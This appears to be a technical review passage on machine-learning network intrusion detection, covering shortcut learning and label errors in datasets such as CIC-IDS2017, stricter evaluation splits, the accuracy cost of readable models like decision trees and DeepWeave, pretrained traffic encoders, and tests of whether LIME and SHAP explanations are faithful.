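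Heartbleed is an attack in which someone sends a server a short message, claims that it is longer, and receives part of the server's memory in reply. A random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 detected it with an F1 of 1.000, but the test data contained only about three Heartbleed flows. In the recorded attacks the connection stayed open between messages, which produced unusually long total gaps between the server's packets. Jacobs and colleagues launched 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed each connection after the leak, and the forest detected none of them. TRUSTEE's tree matched the forest on the original data but would have done better on the new attacks, because its first condition was the size of the server's largest packet, which had hardly changed.

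nPrintML, an automated system, reads the packet headers of each flow as 4,480 separate bits. On CIC-IDS2017 it reached an F1 of 0.999, and the tree showed that it relied heavily on time-to-live bits. The attacks came from outside the test network and the harmless traffic from inside, so these bits revealed the sender's location. Jacobs and colleagues removed the leading features and retrained the model until only the bits for TCP options remained, and F1 was still 0.990. With thousands of columns and little variety in the traffic, some column nearly always gives the answer away.

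nPrintML had an average F1 of 0.282 on 12 hours of traffic from a university campus, labelled using alerts from the signature tool Suricata. It recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. It had learned to identify port scans, which probe a machine for open services, by the absence of a second packet, but most scanners on the campus network sent a second packet.

The last case is Kitsune, the detector that combines 115 features per packet. Jacobs and colleagues examined one of its test recordings, in which the Mirai malware spreads among household devices. A tree with three branches reproduced 94% of the variation in Kitsune's output using only packet counts over two time windows. The attack part has about six times as many packets per second as the harmless part. When Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the attack's packets, Kitsune's error scores fell into the range of harmless traffic.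 They note that this does not make Kitsune unfit for other attacks. But the result weakens this recording as evidence that a detector needs to combine many weak clues, since packet volume alone was enough.

Jacobs and colleagues could analyse only systems with public code and data, and they say that their cases don't represent the whole literature. Later work has found more examples. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) identifies several shortcuts in CIC-IDS2017 and in a dataset of encrypted DNS traffic, attributes them to a lack of variety in the recordings, and proposes adding artificially mixed examples to the training data. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) notes that most methods for finding shortcuts are for images and text, and develops one for classifiers of encrypted traffic.

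### Errors in the datasets

Some faults arise before any model is trained. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, checked CIC-IDS2017 against the original packets. A TCP connection ends normally when each side has sent a packet with the FIN flag. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN packet and put the remaining packets, often just two, in a new flow with the same label. These fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset. Their features depend on the attack tool, so a model can identify the attack without learning anything about the attack itself.

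The labels have a similar weakness. The makers of the dataset labelled flows by address and time, so everything between attacker and victim during an attack counted as malicious, including connections that failed or carried no data. They also used an outdated version of Hulk, a denial-of-service tool, which closed the connections it was supposed to keep open. Engelen and colleagues repaired the flow meter and separated failed attempts from real attacks, which changed more than 20% of the flows. The web brute-force class shrank from 1,507 flows to 151.

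They trained a random forest on each version, with a random 25% of the flows held back for testing.

| Measure | Original data | Repaired data |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted F1, all classes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| F1, botnet traffic | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| F1, web brute force | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| F1, cross-site scripting (very few test flows) | 0.18 | 0.79 |

The overall score did not reflect a change of 0.39 in one class, so a difference of 0.003 between two detectors on the same measure means very little. Part of the improvement comes from counting failed attack attempts as harmless, which removes confusing cases from the attack classes.

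Engelen and colleagues used feature importance to examine what the forest had learned. On the original data, it identified botnet traffic by RST packets, which abort a connection, because about two thirds of the bot's connections had failed. After the repair, the absence of RST packets became an important sign of botnet traffic, which may be another shortcut. The repair did help with Slowhttptest, an attack that holds a server's connections open by sending fragments of requests. The forest began to use the gaps between packets, as a human analyst would.

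Flood and colleagues extended this kind of audit to seven datasets and more than 65 attack classes. They describe six warning signs, which they call "design smells".

| Warning sign | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | An automated tool repeats nearly the same attack | Every denial-of-service attack in CIC-IDS2017 targets one web page, and 97% of the server's replies are about 11,595 bytes |
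| Highly dependent features | A feature unrelated to the attack gives it away | Time-to-live in UNSW-NB15 |
| Unclear ground truth | A class contains traffic that its name doesn't suggest | Three attack classes in UNSW-NB15 overlap heavily |
| Wrong labels | The label doesn't match the flow | Errors in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
| Traffic collapse | Failed attacks leave almost identical flows | Attacks on closed ports |
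| Artificial diversity | Network faults make flows look more varied than they are | Failed connections in CIC-IDS2017 |

Artificial diversity can make a simple task look difficult. A score of 100% would suggest that the task is trivial, but a few malformed flows keep scores at 99.7%, where a complicated model still seems worthwhile. Flood and colleagues demonstrated this with LUCID, a convolutional network that detects denial-of-service attacks from ten measurements on each of a flow's first packets. On CIC-IDS2017, LUCID and a random forest that used total TCP size, total packet size and duration both had an F1 of 0.997. Most of the errors were failed connections, and once Flood and colleagues removed these, the forest made no errors. They conclude that this dataset can't show whether LUCID's complexity helps, not that LUCID is useless on real traffic.

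They also reviewed 38 papers that use these datasets, most from leading conferences. Only a few showed signs that anyone had examined the raw traffic.

### Holding out whole attack campaigns

The usual random split of the data could make test accuracy unreliable even if the labels were correct. One attack campaign can produce thousands of similar flows, and a random split puts some in the training data and others in the test data. A model can then score well by recognising a campaign it has already seen. Duplicate records, such as those in CICIoT2023, can leak between the two sets in the same way.

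Campos measured this effect. The F1 of 0.997 on CIC-IDS2017 came from a random 70/30 split. Campos then ran a stricter test, holding out one campaign at a time and training on the others. The dataset doesn't label campaigns, so Campos approximated them by recording day and treated each denial-of-service tool as a separate campaign.

The table gives F1 for telling attacks from harmless traffic under the strict test. Tree depth is the largest number of conditions a flow can pass through in one tree. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) produced the corrected dataset by rebuilding the flows in CIC-IDS2017 and fixing the labels.

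| Model | Tree depth | CIC-IDS2017 | Corrected CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3 | 0.289 | 0.905 | 0.767 |
| Random forest | 5 | 0.435 | 0.856 | 0.763 |
| Random forest | 7 | 0.447 | 0.861 | 0.686 |
| Random forest | 10 | 0.519 | 0.797 | 0.665 |
| XGBoost | 3 | 0.596 | 0.949 | 0.580 |
| XGBoost | 5 | 0.589 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| XGBoost | 7 | 0.586 | 0.879 | 0.466 |
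| XGBoost | 10 | 0.577 | 0.863 | 0.485 |

The best result on the original CIC-IDS2017 is 0.596, from XGBoost, which missed more than half of the attack flows (recall 0.474). On the corrected data it reached 0.949, with a recall of 0.912. Faults in the data therefore seem to account for much of the fall from 0.997, and the random split had hidden them. The corrected data is also easier in one respect, because Campos kept only successful attacks.

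The fall from 0.997 to 0.596 isn't purely an effect of the split. Campos used default settings and unbalanced data for the random-split models, then tuned the later ones and trained them on fewer harmless flows. The strict test is also harder than many real situations. For example, CIC-IDS2017 has only one distributed denial-of-service campaign, so a model tested on it would have trained on no traffic of this type. Retraining on known attacks would help a security team here, but not against a new kind of attack.

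XGBoost did best with its shallowest trees on all three datasets, which counts against the assumption that a more complex model will detect more. Shallow trees are less able to memorise individual campaigns. The difference between the shallowest and deepest trees was only 0.019 on the original CIC-IDS2017 and larger on the other two datasets. The random forest also did best with shallow trees on those two, but with its deepest trees on CIC-IDS2017. These results don't directly measure how much accuracy a readable model loses, because an ensemble of many shallow trees is still hard to read, and Campos did not run the strict test on a standalone decision tree or a deep network.

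Identifying the type of attack was harder still. On CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 was 0.506, and one model recognised none of the infiltration flows and 0.5% of the password-guessing flows. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the model found a fairly high share of cross-site scripting attacks, which is suspicious because these attacks hide malicious code in web pages and flow features contain none of the page content. Campos suspects that the model had learned some side effect of how the attacks were simulated.

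A strict split also can't remove a shortcut that appears throughout the dataset. On UNSW-NB15, a random forest had a balanced accuracy (the average of its recall on attacks and on harmless traffic) of 99.3% even with campaigns held out. Campos's list of removed features includes a column derived from time-to-live, but not the time-to-live values themselves. If those values remained, the forest could recognise an unseen attack by the same clue it used for the other attacks.

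### Whether flawed tests still rank detectors correctly

Even with inflated scores, benchmarks can still show which detector is better if a shortcut raises every model's score by the same amount. If some models benefit more than others, the ranking may be wrong.

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, tested this on a new dataset, CyberFlowIoT-GICAP. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, point out that researchers have published many new datasets to relieve a long-standing shortage. New datasets can still have the same faults as older ones. In CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, each type of attack has its own recording period, and, excluding one attack category, a single machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows. Roy and Minu trained four models on four sets of features and kept each recording session entirely in the training data or the test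 data. The table shows the average macro-F1 over three splits, in percent.

| Features | LightGBM (boosted trees) | Random forest | Deep network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75, including addresses but not timestamps | 88.36 | 89.11 | 88.66 | 89.86 |
| Without addresses | 88.07 | 89.09 | 88.65 | 89.33 |
| Flow behaviour only (55 features) | 92.58 | 92.59 | 92.55 | 90.62 |
| Flow behaviour and timestamps | 99.28 | 97.37 | 84.07 | 90.62 |

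The deep network is 15 points behind LightGBM with timestamps, but the two are only 0.03 points apart without them. A tree can isolate the hours in which an attack took place with two cut-offs, while a linear model can only give later times a steadily higher or lower score. The deep network's recall on denial-of-service attacks varied widely between splits. The linear model, the easiest of the four to interpret, comes first with all 75 features and last on flow behaviour alone. Most of these averages vary by 6 to 8 points between splits, so gaps of about a point are uncertain, but the gap created by the timestamps is larger and harder to dismiss.

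Leakage does not always raise the overall score either. When Roy and Minu split LightGBM's data randomly instead of by session, its attack recall rose by up to 14 points. On flow behaviour alone, recall rose by 5 points, but precision fell from 86.8% to 73.4% and macro-F1 dropped by 3.9 points, so whether leakage appeared to help depended on the metric.

Flood and colleagues repeated an experiment on UNSW-NB15 and found that the ranking of two detectors reversed after they removed overlapping attack records and suspicious features. One detector was adapted to a new class of attack using 100 examples, and the other was an ordinary neural network with long training. On the original data, the adapted detector had an accuracy of 0.880, compared with 0.848 for the ordinary network. On the cleaned data, the adapted detector scored 0.835 and the ordinary network 0.844.

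The ranking of models in Campos's results also changes between datasets. XGBoost beat the random forest on CIC-IDS2017 (0.596 to 0.519) but lost to it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (0.580 to 0.767). The two datasets contain different traffic, so the reversal may reflect a real difference between the networks. Whatever the cause, a ranking on one of these datasets is weak evidence about the ranking on the other.

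Large gaps may be more trustworthy than small ones, and some appear only after the shortcuts are removed. Roy and Minu's linear model, using flow behaviour alone, scored about two points below the others in macro-F1. But it detected only 29% of the password-guessing flows, compared with 66% for the deep network and 98% for the random forest. The dataset has 223 such flows, too few to affect the overall score much.

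## How much detection is lost when the model must be readable

The loss from readability is the difference in detection between a readable model and an opaque one trained on the same flows. Few published comparisons measure it directly, because most compare neural networks with tree ensembles, which are also hard to read. A random forest beating a neural network is therefore evidence about depth but not about readability.

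| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Not deep | Small tree, short rule list, additive model | Random forest, boosted trees, very large tree |
| Deep | Partly readable designs such as XSEC | Feed-forward, convolutional and recurrent networks, transformers |

A security team that replaces its deep network with boosted trees may lose no detection performance and still be unable to read its detector. The performance lost by using a small, readable tree therefore depends on how well the best opaque model performs, whether that is a deep network or boosted trees.

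### Deep networks against tree ensembles

Researchers outside intrusion detection have long disagreed about whether neural networks or boosted trees do better on tabular data. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,030 public datasets to compare them. It also tested TabPFN, a transformer designed for small datasets and trained on millions of artificial tables. Counting only each family's best result on each of the 1,815 datasets that TabPFN could handle, TabPFN won on 34.5%, neural networks on 33.9% and boosted trees on 31.6%. Boosted trees had a better average rank than neural networks, so the near tie depends on choosing the best of several networks for each dataset.

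All the models ran with default or standard settings. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tuned their models and found that deep networks caught up with boosted trees when they had more computing time and several versions of the same network were combined.

Jiang and colleagues also found that boosted trees tended to do better on datasets with skewed features, and neural networks on datasets with more rows and more categorical columns. Flow tables fit both descriptions to some extent, because their byte counts and durations are usually very skewed but they can have millions of rows.

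In this benchmark, the ranking of models swung widely with fewer than 50 datasets, and some networks and some boosted trees occasionally beat everything else. Intrusion detection papers usually test on two to four datasets. Jiang and colleagues also discarded tasks that were too easy, keeping a dataset only if at least one of four reference models scored between 0.1 and 0.9. This rule excluded any dataset on which all four scored 0.99, as models often do on CIC-IDS2017.

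*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares four tree ensembles and three neural networks on identical folds of four datasets. A tree ensemble had the highest F1 on every dataset: 0.988 on NSL-KDD, 0.993 on UNSW-NB15, 0.999 on CIC-IDS2017 and 0.735 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The best network, a transformer that treats each feature as a token, came within one percentage point on the first three. Roy and Minu found a similarly small gap of 0.03 points between boosted trees and a deep network on flow behaviour. There is little sign that depth either helps or does much harm on a table of flow features.

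### How DeepWeave combines rules with a network

*A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a single decision tree, which is readable, with a random forest and a linear classifier on CIC-IDS2017. The forest performed best, followed by the tree, which raised a few more false alarms. All three scored very high, but the only attack was distributed denial of service, which floods a server with traffic from many machines and is easy to recognise from flow features.

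Saad, Bardhi and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *DEEPWEAVE*. As baselines for their own detector, DeepWeave, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, logistic regression and a neural network on the same flows. DeepWeave combines a neural network with readable rules, which it builds in five steps for each type of attack.

1. Compare the distribution of every feature in the attack with its distribution in harmless traffic, and keep the 12 features that differ most.
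2. Turn these into conditions such as "the SYN rate is at least τ". The threshold τ is a quantile of harmless traffic, for example the value that 99.5% of harmless flows stay below.
3. Join up to three conditions into a rule.
4. Check the rule on separate data, and drop it if its precision falls by more than 0.20 or its false-positive rate rises by more than 0.05.
5. Give the rule a role. A "sufficient" rule has a precision of at least 0.90 and a false-positive rate of at most 1.5%. A "helper" is looser: it must catch at least 35% of the attack with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. A "disqualifier" is a reliable sign of some other class and counts against this one.

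Saad and colleagues then removed by hand any rules that relied on known quirks of the recordings.

A hard threshold of 100 SYN packets per second would treat rates of 99 and 101 as opposites. DeepWeave instead gives each numerical condition a degree of truth between 0 and 1, σ(κ(v − τ)), where σ is the sigmoid function, v is the flow's value, τ is the threshold and κ is the steepness, which training adjusts. If τ is 100 and κ is 0.1, a rate of 100 gives 0.50, 110 gives 0.73 and 130 gives 0.95.

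DeepWeave combines the rules and the network in a probabilistic logic program, a set of if-then rules whose facts hold with some probability. It uses the language DeepProbLog, which lets a neural network supply some of those probabilities. If the network gives a flow a 30% chance of being a SYN flood, the program treats "the network predicts a SYN flood" as a fact with probability 0.30. The program then computes the probability that the facts and rules prove each class, and DeepWeave picks the class with the highest probability. During training, the error passes back through the logic to update the network's weights, while the features and structure of the rules stay fixed.

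Sometimes the network and the rules disagree. A "coupling policy" determines which combinations of evidence count as a proof. Under the policy called Guarded,

support for an attack = N ∧ (S ∨ H)

support for harmless = N₀ ∧ ¬(any sufficient rule),

where N and N₀ are the network's verdicts for the attack and for harmless traffic, S is a sufficient rule and H a helper rule. Suppose the network gives 0.30 to a SYN flood and 0.70 to harmless traffic, while a sufficient rule holds with probability 0.90 and a helper with 0.50. If these are independent, at least one rule holds with probability 1 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95. Support for the attack is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285, and support for harmless is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. DeepWeave raises an alert that the network alone would have missed. If no rule for the attack applies, its support is zero, however confident the network is.

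The choice of policy matters a great deal. These are the results on CIC-IDS2017 flows with 5,000 labelled flows per attack class:

| Policy | What can raise an alert | Macro-F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | Network and a rule together; a sufficient rule can also suppress a "harmless" verdict | 0.921 | 0.7% |
| Anchored | A sufficient rule alone, or the network with helper rules, unless a disqualifier applies | 0.919 | 0.8% |
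| Hard Gate | Network and a rule together | 0.916 | 0.9% |
| Same-Class Boost | The network, with extra weight from sufficient rules | 0.810 | 1.8% |
| Deferred | The network, with rules consulted only when its top two classes are close | 0.789 | 2.0% |
| Safety Net | Either one alone | 0.715 | 6.1% |

The three policies that never let the network raise an alert without a rule did best, but this ranking does not hold everywhere. When Saad and colleagues combined packet and flow data from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Anchored fell to 0.828 and Deferred rose to 0.985. A team would have to choose the policy for its own network, using data held out from the final test.

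### What the readable models lost

The table gives macro-F1 on CIC-IDS2017 flows for different amounts of labelled data. Each figure is an average over five random training samples, and "DeepWeave" means the Guarded policy.

| Model | 50 per attack class | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | False-positive rate at 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.452 | 0.673 | 0.726 | 0.853 | 5.3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.443 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.500 | 22.1% |
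| Rules alone | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.603 | 0.664 | 12.4% |
| Random forest | 0.679 | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.891 | 2.9% |
| Boosted trees | 0.574 | 0.778 | 0.825 | 0.936 | 2.7% |
| Neural network | 0.595 | 0.762 | 0.789 | about 0.79 | 1.3% |
| DeepWeave | 0.849 | 0.904 | 0.921 | 0.925 | 0.7% |

With 5,000 flows per class, the decision tree is 0.063 behind the neural network and 0.099 behind the boosted trees. Both gaps are uncertain, because the scores of the tree and the boosted trees varied by nearly 0.06 between training samples. With 10,000 flows the tree overtakes the network, though its score then varied by 0.10. The tree also beat the network when Saad and colleagues classified single packets from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 by their header fields. At 5,000 per class the tree reached 0.881, the network 0.863 and the random forest 0.995, so the loss in that test came from replacing many trees with one,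 not from giving up the network.

The tree compares less well on false-positive rate. On a network with a million harmless flows a day, it would raise about 53,000 false alarms, compared with 13,000 for the neural network and 27,000 for the boosted trees. All three are too many for an analyst to review, but the tree raises about four times as many as the neural network, a difference that the macro-F1 gap of 0.063 does not show.

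Macro-F1 also depends heavily on two rare classes in this test. Bot traffic and web attacks each make up only 0.4% of the 111,301 attack flows in the test set, or about 445 flows, but each counts for a sixth of the score. Raising a model's F1 on web attacks alone from 0.5 to 0.9 would add 0.067 to its macro-F1, more than the gap between the tree and the network. Both classes also had too few flows to supply 5,000 different training examples each. Judging by their share of the test set, the training set held about 1,300 of each. When the task was only to tell attacks from harmless traffic, the tree's F1 at 5,000 was 0.936 and the forest's was 0.963.

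It isn't clear how readable the tree was, because Saad and colleagues do not give its size. The rules have at most three conditions each, so an analyst could follow any one of them, but on their own they did much worse than the tree. They also gained little from more labelled data, since their structure was fixed in advance. Logistic regression did worse still, and its false-positive rate never fell below about 22%. On these flows, the tree scored about 0.10 lower than boosted trees, and logistic regression scored more than 0.30 lower.

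DeepWeave scored 0.921, better than any baseline, and gave a named rule for every attack alert, but part of its advantage came from extra information. Saad and colleagues built the rules once, from a larger pool of past labelled traffic, and used them at every training size. At 50 flows per class, the baselines had only those few examples, while DeepWeave also had rules distilled from many more. Saad and colleagues acknowledge this difference. A fair comparison would be with boosted trees trained on the same pool. With 10,000 flows per class, boosted trees were already ahead, at 0.936 to 0.925.

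The rules may be hard to reproduce. In a separate test with 500 flows per class, Saad and colleagues generated new rules by several methods and ran each once under the Guarded policy. Rules built automatically from traffic data gave a macro-F1 of 0.430, and rules based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, gave 0.440. Rules proposed by two language models, Codex and Claude, reached 0.767 and 0.703, while the existing rules reached 0.841. The existing rules also raised false alarms on 1.16% of harmless flows, compared with 0.06% for the automatic rules, so some of the gap arises because they flag traffic more readily. Even so, a team can't count on the automatic procedure to reproduce the headline result on its own network.

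Some of the rules would not work on another network. One sufficient rule for bot traffic looks for destination port 8080 and a certain TCP window size, and one for denial of service looks for port 80 and the FIN flag. Saad and colleagues note that port values like these reflect the recordings. The flow test also used a random split, and Campos's stricter tests suggest that all the scores in the table are too high. An engineer can see the port number in a rule and delete it, which is harder to do with the neural network's weights.

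DeepWeave is only partly readable because the proof behind an alert includes the network's probability, and the network remains a black box. It also takes about 278 microseconds per flow, compared with 23 for boosted trees.

The same experiment bears on the claim that deep anomaly detectors notice attacks that nobody has labelled. Saad and colleagues trained Kitsune on harmless traffic and ran it over the original CIC-IDS2017 recordings, where it detected attacks with an F1 of 0.734. It did well on floods and port scans, but its ROC-AUC for password guessing against file-transfer servers was 0.045, which means it ranked a random attack of this kind as less suspicious than a random harmless example about 95% of the time. The comparison with the supervised models isn't exact, because Kitsune saw no attack labels and was tested on different traffic.

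### Where deep networks should have the advantage

Tables of flow features suit trees partly because an expert has already chosen the features. *Deep Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification* (2018) gives the usual argument for deep learning on raw traffic, that a network needs no expert to select features, which helps when new kinds of traffic keep appearing. It adds that deep networks can learn very complicated patterns. If deep networks have a real advantage, it should show up in packet contents and order, which the flow meter discards.

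Zhou and colleagues' deep network showed no such advantage on raw packet contents, though it may have been a weak example. Pretrained traffic encoders are a more ambitious attempt. Developers hide some of the bytes in a large amount of unlabelled traffic and train a transformer or similar network to fill them in, much as language models such as BERT are trained. They then add a small classifier and train it on labelled examples of a particular task. Several of these encoders have reached reported accuracies of up to 98% on encrypted traffic.

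Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, doubted these results because well-encrypted bytes look random, so the visible ones give no clue to the hidden ones. They retested five encoders, and their hardest task was to identify which of 120 websites a single encrypted packet belonged to. Earlier single-packet studies had split the packets at random, so packets from one connection could be in both the training and the test data. Because TCP numbers each connection's bytes from a random starting point, packets from the same connection carry similar sequence numbers. An encoder can match a test packet to a training packet by its number and copy that packet's label.

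Zhao and colleagues therefore kept each connection entirely on one side of the split. They also tested how much the encoder had learned in pretraining by freezing it and training only the small classifier on the labelled data. The table gives accuracy on the 120 websites.

| Encoder | Random split, whole model trained | Strict split, whole model trained | Strict split, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
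| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% | 10.9% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% | 15.5% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% | 8.8% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% | 29.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% | 1.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Experiments on ET-BERT confirmed that its accuracy under the random split depended on sequence numbers and timestamps. When Zhao and colleagues scrambled these fields in the test packets only, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. When they replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and trained the model again, it reached 97.1%, so pretraining had contributed almost nothing.

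Pcap-Encoder, the last row, is the researchers' own design. They trained it to answer questions about packet headers, such as the destination address, and to ignore the encrypted content. It held up much better than the others but still lost to ordinary tree ensembles. Under the strict split, LightGBM reached a macro-F1 of 82.4% using header fields the researchers picked, compared with 69.2% for Pcap-Encoder with the whole model trained. A simple neural network using the same fields as LightGBM reached 68.8%. All three relied on IP addresses, which can identify a website's server directly. Without them, LightGBM fell to 40.6%, the simple network to 30.5% and Pcap-Encoder, with its encoder frozen, to 13.0%.

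Recognising websites is a different task from detecting attacks. On the task closest to intrusion detection, distinguishing malware traffic from ordinary application traffic, every encoder scored at least 97.6%, even when frozen and under the strict split. Zhao and colleagues consider that task very easy. Their results therefore undermine the claims for pretraining but do not show that the encoders would miss intrusions.

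The encoders did better with whole flows, where the order, size and timing of packets are available. With the whole model trained, netFound identified the website with 90.8% accuracy under the strict split, but with the encoder frozen it reached only 28.0%. Its input excludes IP addresses and ports, so it must have learned from the other header fields and from the packets' sizes, directions and timing. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a deep network can extract something useful from a sequence. But the flow test did not include a tree ensemble, and a forest that used the sizes and gaps of the first few packets might have done as well.

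Later work has either repaired these encoders or moved away from their design. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) examines four of them on five datasets and finds shared weaknesses, including reliance on packet contents and a tendency to place different traffic in a narrow part of the representation space. Correcting these weaknesses raised F1 by up to 0.35 without changing the networks' architecture, so the poor scores may understate what such encoders can do. *ProtoTab* (2026) notes that controlling for leakage lowers the scores of representative models by more than 20 percentage points, and proposes giving a network the header fields as a table, with each packet's order and time. This input is similar to the kind on which trees already do well.

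### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies reliably measures how much detection is lost when the model must be readable. Saad and colleagues come closest, but they used a random split and a tree of unknown size. *IDSForge* concludes that interpretability "need not cost accuracy", also from a random split. The stricter tests by Campos and by Roy and Minu included neither a standalone decision tree nor a rule list.

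A decisive study would use repaired labels, hold out whole attack campaigns and give every model the same flows. It would compare a decision tree, a rule list and an additive model, each at several sizes, with boosted trees and a well-tuned deep network. Varying the sizes would show how much each extra rule improves detection. In a second round, the deep network would read the packet sequence while the trees used features computed from the same sequence, because depth is most likely to help there.

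A fair comparison would also need to measure recall at the same low false-positive rate, since a model can gain recall by raising more alerts. Small readable models may have the most difficulty here. A tree with ten leaves gives at most ten different scores, so an engineer has only a few thresholds to choose from, and possibly none that flags just one harmless flow in 10,000 and still catches most attacks.

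## Whether explanations match what the detector does

If small readable models miss too many attacks at a low false-positive rate, a security team will have to keep an opaque detector and explain its alerts afterwards. Those explanations need to match what the detector does, which is hard to check because nobody has the correct explanation to compare them with. Researchers use five indirect tests instead, but an explanation can pass any one of them and still be wrong.

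### The five tests

A deletion test replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest with neutral values, such as their averages, and measures how far the detector's score falls. A large fall shows that the detector relies on those features. Researchers often report the correlation between the importance the explanation assigns to features and the fall in score when they are replaced. The correlation is 1 if importance and the fall in score rise together, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the features ranked highest tend to affect the score least.

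A small fall is harder to interpret, because the detector may still use the feature. Suppose a detector raises an alert if either the packet count or the byte count is high, and a flood raises both. Replacing the packet count alone changes nothing, although the detector uses it. When features work together, the falls can instead overstate their combined contribution. In the earlier example with the SYN rate and the duration, replacing one feature at a time lowers the score by 0.70 and 0.40. These falls add up to more than the whole rise of 0.80, because each includes the 0.30 that the features add jointly. SHAP's attributions of 0.55 and 0.25 add up to the full rise but match neither fall.

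Some researchers retrain the detector without the features the explanation ranks highest, but this tests whether other features can replace them, not whether the original detector used them. When Jacobs and colleagues retrained nPrintML this way, its F1 hardly dropped because the data contained so many substitutes, even though the original model had relied on the removed features.

A repeatability test explains the same alert several times and compares the top features, often using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two top-five lists with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67. A low score shows that random sampling affects the explanation. A high score means little by itself, since a program that always returned "destination port" would score 1. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT use no random numbers once their settings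 are fixed, so they score 1 automatically, as does XSEC.

Another test compares the lists of important features that different explanation methods give for the same alert. Two methods may agree because they share a flaw, such as the same bad baseline, or disagree because the detector uses two features that carry the same information.

A robustness test changes a network flow slightly and checks whether the explanation stays similar. An explanation is of little use to an analyst if one extra packet changes it completely. But a detector may use different features on either side of a threshold, in which case a faithful explanation should change too.

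Finally, researchers can compare the explanation with the features that experts consider important. This tests the detector and the explanation together. Tan and colleagues' Wi-Fi detector had learned to rely on the radio channel, which an expert would be unlikely to list as a sign of attack. A faithful explanation of that detector would therefore do badly.

### Impossible inputs

Suppose a detector flags a UDP flow that belongs to a flood of DNS replies. The flow has no SYN or FIN flags, because only TCP uses them. Standard LIME makes altered copies of the flow by adding random noise to the numerical columns, so many of the copies are UDP flows with TCP flags. No such flows exist in real traffic or in the training data, so the detector's scores for them are more or less arbitrary. LIME still fits its linear model to these scores and may list the SYN count as a reason for the alert.

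Two detectors can therefore behave identically on all real traffic and get different explanations. For example, adding a rule that raises the score of any UDP flow with a SYN flag would not change a detector's scores on a real network, but it would change what LIME reports.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an explainer runs the detector only on inputs that obey a stated set of traffic rules, any two detectors that give those inputs the same scores get the same explanation. If the explainer also uses inputs that break the rules, the explanations can differ. For explainers that use gradients, the detectors' gradients must match as well as their scores. For example, let u be a flow's packet rate and v its SYN count, which is 0 for every UDP flow. Detectors that compute u and u + v score all UDP flows the same, but the gradient with respect to v is 0 for the first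 and 1 for the second.

SHAP's usual shortcut, which treats the features as independent, causes the same problem, and *HiFi XAI* criticises both SHAP and LIME for that assumption.

### An audit with valid inputs

El-Mahmoud and colleagues built versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT that account for four kinds of rules. Durations and counts can't be negative. The average packet size can't be smaller than the minimum or larger than the maximum. TCP flags must be zero for non-TCP traffic. A column determined by other columns, such as the range of packet sizes, must be consistent with them.

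Their protocol-aware LIME first draws a protocol for each copy in proportion to its frequency in the training data. It takes the other categorical features from training flows with that protocol, adds noise to the numerical features, and corrects any rule violations before the detector scores the copy. The linear fit is unchanged. One drawback is that many copies of a UDP flow will be TCP flows, which are valid but not very close to the alert.

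Integrated Gradients needs a different change because, on a straight path from a row of zeros to a TCP flow, the protocol column takes values such as 0.5, which no real flow has. The protocol-aware version changes the numerical features gradually, then switches each categorical feature in a single step.

The audit covers four datasets and three detector families. The table gives the results for LIME. Repeatability is the Jaccard index of the top features, and faithfulness is the correlation from a deletion test.

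| Detector | Dataset | Repeatability, standard | Repeatability, protocol-aware | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, protocol-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | NSL-KDD | 0.17 | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Deep network | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Deep network | UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| Deep network | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.30 |
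| Random forest | NSL-KDD | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Random forest | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Random forest | UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| XGBoost | NSL-KDD | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| XGBoost | CIC-IDS2017 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| XGBoost | UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| XGBoost | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.31 | −0.07 |

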